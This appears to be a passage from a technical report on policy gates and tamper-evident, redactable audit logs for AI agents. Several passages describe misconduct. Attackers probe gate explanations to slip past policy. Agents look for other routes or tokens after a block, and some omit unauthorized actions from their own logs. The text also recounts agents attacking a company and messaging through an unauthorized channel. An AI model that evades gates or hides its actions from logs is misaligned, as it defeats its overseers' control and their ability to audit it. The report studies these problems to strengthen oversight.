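
After blocking an action, the gate has to send the agent a message. Auto mode and PolicyGuide both include the reason for the block, and auto mode adds an instruction not to get around it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a gate that blocks an email because it would send out sensitive data under the influence of an untrusted source, then returns that reason with a suggestion not to write to outside addresses.

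An honest agent that is told why its call was blocked can correct its mistake or explain the refusal. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer wanted to cancel a reservation that didn't qualify for cancellation. The gate blocked the agent's cancellation call and gave the reason. The agent didn't try again, explained the policy to the customer, and held to it when the customer demanded that a supervisor override it.

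When KAIJU's gate blocks a tool, it withholds the reason from the model and returns the same general error as it would for a broken tool. Guerin and Guerin argue that explanations let an attacker probe the policy, changing the request each time until one gets through. They cite a study by Nasr and colleagues (2025) in which attackers who adapted to 12 defences beat each one more than 90% of the time.

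Those defences relied on training, prompts or filters, where different wording may change the result. KAIJU's gate is ordinary code that compares each action with fixed limits. Knowing that deletion is above the agent's limit doesn't help an attacker who can't raise that limit. Mellafe Zuvic's gate, also ordinary code, held even against an attacking model that received the gate's reasons. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for a classifier like auto mode's than for KAIJU.

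Withholding the reason for a refusal also carries a risk. When a tool fails, KAIJU automatically tries different inputs or another tool, and it has no option to ask the user. If the model can't distinguish a refusal from a fault, it will look for another way to perform the action the gate blocked. The agent at PocketOS similarly looked for a token after a credential failed.

Guerin and Guerin measured speed and how many queries their system finished, but didn't compare agents that received reasons with agents that didn't. Kang and colleagues came slightly closer to that comparison when they tested PolicyGuard, which checks only write actions and explains what is missing when it blocks one. It raised the share of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts by 12 percentage points in the airline tests, but by only about one point in telecoms. PolicyGuide, which also tells the agent the next step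 before it goes wrong, raised that share by 42 points in telecoms. An explanation after a refusal may come too late if the agent has already skipped several steps.

A gate can give the agent a useful reason for a refusal without revealing everything. For customer 4417, it could reply that the export needs a current engagement covering all seven years, and that the agent should ask the account manager for one. An attacker who reads this learns which document is missing but still can't create it in the company's records. If a classifier made the decision, the gate could name the forbidden action but leave out the wording that triggered the refusal.

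## What the log must keep and what can be redacted

A gate can withhold some of the reasons for a decision from the agent, but it should log all of them for reviewers. A reviewer checking why the gate allowed customer 4417's export needs to see the evidence behind that decision. The evidence may include bank details, private phone numbers or access keys, which are often the data the gate was protecting.

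A log that keeps everything becomes a second copy of the data that is difficult to delete. As Oswal notes in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026), entries in audit logs are linked and signed so that nobody can change them unnoticed, and companies keep the logs for years. Deleting a customer's entry would break the links.

### What a decision record needs

A reviewer who wasn't present needs at least these parts:

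| Part of the record | What it lets a reviewer check |
|---|---|
| Exact action, with recipient, data and quantity | Whether the approval covered this action |
| Principal | On whose authority the agent acted |
| Evidence references, with versions and verification status | What the gate relied on, and who had checked it |
| Policy version | Which rules applied that day |
| Outcome and reason | Whether the gate followed those rules |
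| Time | Whether the approval was still live |
| Resulting effect | Whether the action ran, failed or ran twice |

Published log formats often lack some of the fields a log must keep. Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a draft internet standard for agent identity lists seven minimum audit fields, which include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that an agent sent an email without showing the recipient.

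*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a fuller record with eight fields: the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, the call that ran, its effects, the sources the agent read, the software versions, and any delegation from another agent. The record leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because it may contain private material and some providers forbid logging it. None of the fields is for marking whether anyone has checked a claim.

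Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a staged incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one policy check. A text search of plain logs returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a search on the policy field returned only the correct one.

The gate should record each event as it happens. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance against waiting until a task ends to reconstruct its records. By then, the approval or the engagement letter may have changed.

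### How Mandato chains its records

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a signed permission. It writes a record for each decision:

r = (t, c↓, M, δ, π, h)

- **t** is the time.
- **c↓** is the call, with sensitive values replaced by commitments, which fix a value without displaying it.
- **M** points to the exact permissions that applied, with their versions.
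- **δ** is the outcome.
- **π** lists the result of each rule.
- **h** is a hash that links the record to the one before it.

The tuple has no place for the effect of the call, although Racioppi writes that the program also logs what tools return.

The hash of record number i is:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the record without its own hash, ∥ means "joined to", and H is the hash function that produces the fingerprint. If someone edits record 41, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one that went into record 42, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the break.

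Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the company needs to give the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals. Mandato's design uses a timestamping service for this. Racioppi acknowledges that a dishonest operator can still drop a record before the next timestamp. Mandato is still being built, and the paper includes a plan for measuring its speed and completeness but no results.

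### Why a plain hash of a phone number can be reversed

The simplest way to keep content out of a log is to store a reference, such as "engagement letter 19, version 3", and leave the letter in its own system. The reviewer then needs permission to open the letter, and the company has to keep that version for as long as it may need to justify the decision. If the log also stores a hash of the letter, the reviewer can detect any later change to the text.

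Some values are not stored anywhere outside the log, so designers replace them with hashes. Hashing hides very little if there are few possible values. For a ten-digit phone number, an attacker can hash all 10 billion possibilities and compare the results with the log. At 10 million attempts a second, this takes at most about 17 minutes, and the attacker can save the results to look up every other hashed phone number in the log immediately.

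A salted commitment prevents this by adding a long random number, the salt:

C = H(s ∥ v)

The system works through four steps:

1. It generates a new salt s for the value v. With 128 random bits, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible salts.
2. It puts only C in the log, and keeps s and v in a separate store.
3. To prove the value to an auditor, the company discloses s and v. The auditor recomputes C and compares.
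4. To erase the value, the company destroys every copy of s and v. C stays in the log, so the chain still verifies, but nobody can test guesses against it.

A salt stored beside the commitment in the log does not give this protection, because an attacker can include it in each guess and still finish in 17 minutes.

Oswal's system, which is running in a few private pilots, takes one hash of all the values in a call before it removes any of them. The company can therefore change which fields it discloses later without altering old hashes. The published formula contains no salt, and Oswal notes that anyone with the right set of values can confirm that they match the hash. This lets an auditor check a record, but it also lets an attacker who knows everything about a payment except the account number test guesses at that number.

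The gate often needs only part of a value. A rule about emailing outsiders, for instance, needs the recipient's domain but not the full address. Oswal sorts fields into those that reach the gate unchanged, those that reach it in a reduced form, and those that never leave the agent's environment. Of 19 fields in the system's sample policies, 11 reach the gate unchanged, six reach it in reduced form and two stay in the agent's environment.

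Reducing a value correctly is difficult. An early version of the software was meant to strip identifiers from file paths by recognizing their format, but it left "patient-record-778812" intact because the number was attached to words. The current version drops the whole file name. This protects names and record numbers, but a policy can no longer treat file types differently.

### How aiAuthZ redacts a record

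A company that wants to keep the full content for a while can encrypt it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that stores messages, arguments and results in encrypted columns. Each row's hash covers the decision and a fingerprint of the content, but not the encrypted text.

When a row passes its retention date, the gateway clears the encrypted columns, marks the row as redacted, and adds a record of the redaction to the chain. It never deletes the row. The chain still verifies after redaction because none of the hashed data has changed.

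Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, although the gateway removes the encrypted text and keeps its master key. If an old backup still has the encrypted text, that key may open it, so the company has to clear its backups too. The reason recorded for each decision can also reveal content. One example in the paper is "path_denied:/etc/passwd". If the blocked path contained a patient's name, the name would probably remain in the log after redaction.

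The gateway added at most 0.03 milliseconds to each decision, including two encrypted database writes. The paper gives no timing for redaction. It says that if someone rewrites the entire table, only a hash held elsewhere can reveal the change. It also says that the gateway has the same secret key as each user and could forge a user's message, so its records don't prove to an outsider that the user sent it.

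### Destroying a key and disclosing one record

Destroying the key makes every copy of the encrypted text unreadable at once, including backups. *Agent Flight Recorder* also uses keys for selective disclosure, which lets an auditor read only some of the records. Each batch of events has a key derived from a master secret, and each event has a key derived from its batch key. A company can give an auditor the keys to three events out of 1,000, and the auditor can't use them to open the others.

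The same arrangement makes erasure harder. Deleting one event's key doesn't erase the event while the batch key exists, because the system can regenerate the event's key from it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say the company must destroy or replace the batch key. By the same logic, it must also make sure nobody can regenerate the batch key from the master secret.

Each batch in the main tests had 100 events. To erase one of them, a company would first have to re-encrypt the 99 it wanted to keep. A separate random key for each customer would be easier to destroy, but the company would have more keys to protect.

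Keeping a tamper-evident record takes little time or storage. In mostly simulated work, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds, because the system signs a summary at the end of each batch. Publishing the summaries for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. None of the timed configurations includes encryption, so the extra time and storage needed for erasable records are still unknown.

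### Customer 4417's export before and after redaction

Suppose the gate allows the account manager to send the auditor one year of invoices. Six months later, the company redacts the entry and destroys the salts and the encryption key:

| Part | When the gate writes it | After redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Export 2025 invoices for customer 4417 to lee@auditor.example | Same, with a salted commitment in place of the address |
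| File | Encrypted copy and salted commitment | Salted commitment only |
| Principal | Employee 208, verified by company sign-on; support agent version 2.4 | Unchanged |
| Claim in chat | "My director approved this"; unverified; not relied on | Words removed; claim of approval; unverified; not relied on |
| Role | Manages account 4417; customer database version 31; verified | Unchanged |
| Approval | Number 552, version 2; approval system; verified and live | Unchanged |
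| Engagement | Letter 19, version 3, covers 2025; verified | Unchanged |
| Recipient check | Matches supplier register version 88; verified | Unchanged |
| Policy | Export policy version 12 | Unchanged |
| Outcome | Allowed at 10:04:07 on 6 October 2026; every rule passed | Unchanged |
| Effect | Mail server accepted message 771 at 10:04:09 | Unchanged |
| Redaction | None | Address, chat text and file removed on 6 April 2027 under retention rule 4 |

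An auditor can still establish who asked, which approval the gate used, whether that approval was live, which policy applied and whether the mail server accepted the file. The auditor can also see that the gate didn't rely on the woman's statement. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) suggests eight questions that a log of work shared by people and agents should answer. They include who delegated the task, which version of the agent did it, and whether a third party can verify that nobody altered the record.

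The auditor can no longer check whether the file contained bank details that the approval excluded. The auditor also can't confirm the address from the log alone, but can look it up in version 88 of the supplier register if the company has kept that version. The reference to the register preserves the evidence, but it also makes it possible to trace a person's details. The redacted entry still includes an employee number and a customer number, so it isn't anonymous.

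This works well because the decision was based on verified records. If a model had judged whether the user consented, her exact words would be the evidence, and a reviewer who found only "user consent: yes" couldn't tell whether the model was right. If a person confirmed the export, the log has to keep exactly what the confirmation screen showed.

Free text is a problem in any design because it can contain sensitive content. CHAP's sample record of a reviewer's edit includes the final message to a customer and a remark about the customer's "repeated failures". Shahid and colleagues recommend references, hashes and encrypted storage for sensitive content, but acknowledge that their protocol doesn't fully solve the problem of keeping evidence confidential.

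### When redaction makes a claim look verified

Suppose the gate had written the woman's claim as one sentence, "Caller states, unverified, that her director approved the export." A redaction tool removes the sentence because it describes a person but leaves the field's label, so the entry now reads "Director approval: [redacted]". A reviewer could reasonably assume that the marker hides a real approval. The chain still verifies because its hash covers a fingerprint of the original sentence.

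Hu found that summaries passed between agents lose the warning "unverified". In a redacted log the loss may be permanent, because nobody can recover the word if the company has destroyed the decryption key. An agent that later reads the log might also treat the entry as a precedent.

One of Zhao's constructed examples shows how redaction could hide a violation. A company's policy requires a grant from its authorization server for every email that carries an attachment to an outsider. One email has such a grant. The second doesn't; its log entry shows only that a user clicked to confirm in the agent's chat window. A redaction tool that shortened both entries to "approved: yes" would make the second email look authorized.

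As with messages between agents, the verification status therefore needs its own field that the redaction tool can't change. The chain's hash should cover this field directly. If the status is missing, reviewers should treat the claim as unverified.

### A chain cannot prove that every event was recorded

A hash chain can show whether anyone has changed the entries in a log, but not whether an action was left out of it from the start. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In the first, the agent sends two authorized exports and logs both. In the second, it also sends a third, unauthorized export and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, and every signature and hash is valid in both. Someone who reads only the log can't tell which history happened, so the log alone can't support a claim that every export was authorized.

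A second record, written by a system the agent doesn't control, can reveal the omission. Zhao cites a preprint in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in agents' records. A hash chain kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

For exports, the mail server can supply the second record. A reviewer would check that every message on the mail server has a gate entry, and that every export the gate allowed has a message. The reviewer needs the message number to match the two, so redaction must leave it in both logs. Even then, the reviewer will miss any export that left by a route neither system covers.

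A missing record doesn't prove a violation either. In another of Zhao's examples, the company loses an hour of its authorization server's log while moving it to new storage. An email sent in that hour has no surviving record of a grant, but the grant may have existed. Zhao argues that the verdict should be "undecidable", with a separate finding that the company lost the log. A redacted field should get the same treatment if the decision depended on it.

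### What the law asks for

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires the companies that provide these systems to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 puts a similar duty on the organizations that use the systems. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

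Like the oversight duties in Article 14, these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. They may never apply to customer 4417's support agent. As Zhao notes, Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any personal data in the log. A company may log only the personal data that its purpose requires, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as necessary. People can ask the company to erase their data, but it may refuse where it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or handle a legal claim. Companies must also be able to show that they comply with the GDPR, which is a reason to keep some records.

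The AI Act's duty to keep logs for six months does not justify storing every message for ten years. An erasure request also does not automatically oblige a company to destroy the evidence that it handled an export properly. Whether destroying an encryption key counts as erasure is less certain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say this depends on the jurisdiction, how long the company keeps the data, and whether the remaining details can still be linked to someone.

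In the United States, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence also asked in a concept paper on agent identity how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and traceable to a person's authorization, but it set no requirements. NIST's general catalogue of security controls already covers protecting audit records from unauthorized changes and deletion, according to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*. A documented redaction under a retention rule is compatible with that control because the company has authorized it.

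### Full retention or minimal retention

The main argument for keeping everything is that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal security evaluation. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) recounts that investigators found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board nobody had authorized. A logging rule that kept only payments, exports and approvals might have discarded those messages as routine.

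Full records also help people challenge a decision. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to contest what an agent did on their behalf, which is difficult if the company has kept only its own verdict. Full records also help the company find mistakes in its own rules. Yu and colleagues replayed old conversations through a payment rule and found that it worked backwards, which they couldn't have done with a log of only outcomes.

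Supporters of minimal retention reply that a full log gives an attacker everything in one place. If the gate blocks an agent from exporting seven years of bank details but the log keeps a copy of the file, the data is still at risk. Encryption helps only while the keys are safe. Most of the questions in customer 4417's case can be answered with a reference, a version and a status, without the content.

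Brömme takes a middle position, in which the company decides by risk which events get their own tamper-evident records. Approvals, exports and permission changes are recorded this way at once, while routine messages stay in local storage and share a periodic hash. The hash can prove that a message hasn't changed, but it doesn't help an investigator if the company has already deleted the message.

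A company could also keep the decision record for years but destroy the key to the encrypted content after a few months. The right number of months depends on how long it takes to discover mistakes. An export that covers the wrong years, for example, might go unnoticed until the next audit.

### An audit exercise to test what can go

Zhao proposes a test that could replace much of this argument with evidence, but has not run it. Researchers would start with decisions for which they have complete records and know the right answer. They would plant violations such as a lapsed approval, a changed recipient, an unverified claim that the gate relied on, and an export missing from the log. Then they would delete fields or whole records, and in some cases re-sign the shortened log so that it still passed verification.

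To help a company decide what to redact, researchers could give auditors each case in one of three forms, chosen at random: the full content, the redacted entry in the table above, or only the outcome and policy version. The auditors would answer "authorized", "unauthorized" or "cannot tell" without knowing what the researchers had planted. The researchers would count correct answers and false accusations, and record how long each case took. "Cannot tell" would count as correct when the remaining evidence wasn't enough to decide the case.

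The researchers would also report how many cases each version of the log left unsettled, since a nearly empty log could otherwise score well. Each version would need about 200 independent judgments, as many as each group in the proposed trial of approval methods. A second team would try to recover names, addresses and phone numbers from the redacted logs by guessing and by using any other company records an attacker could plausibly obtain.

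Repeating the exercise with one field removed at a time would show which fields the auditors need. If they do as well without the chat text, the company can delete it early. If they start to mistake unverified claims for approvals, the company has redacted too much, even if every hash in the chain still verifies.
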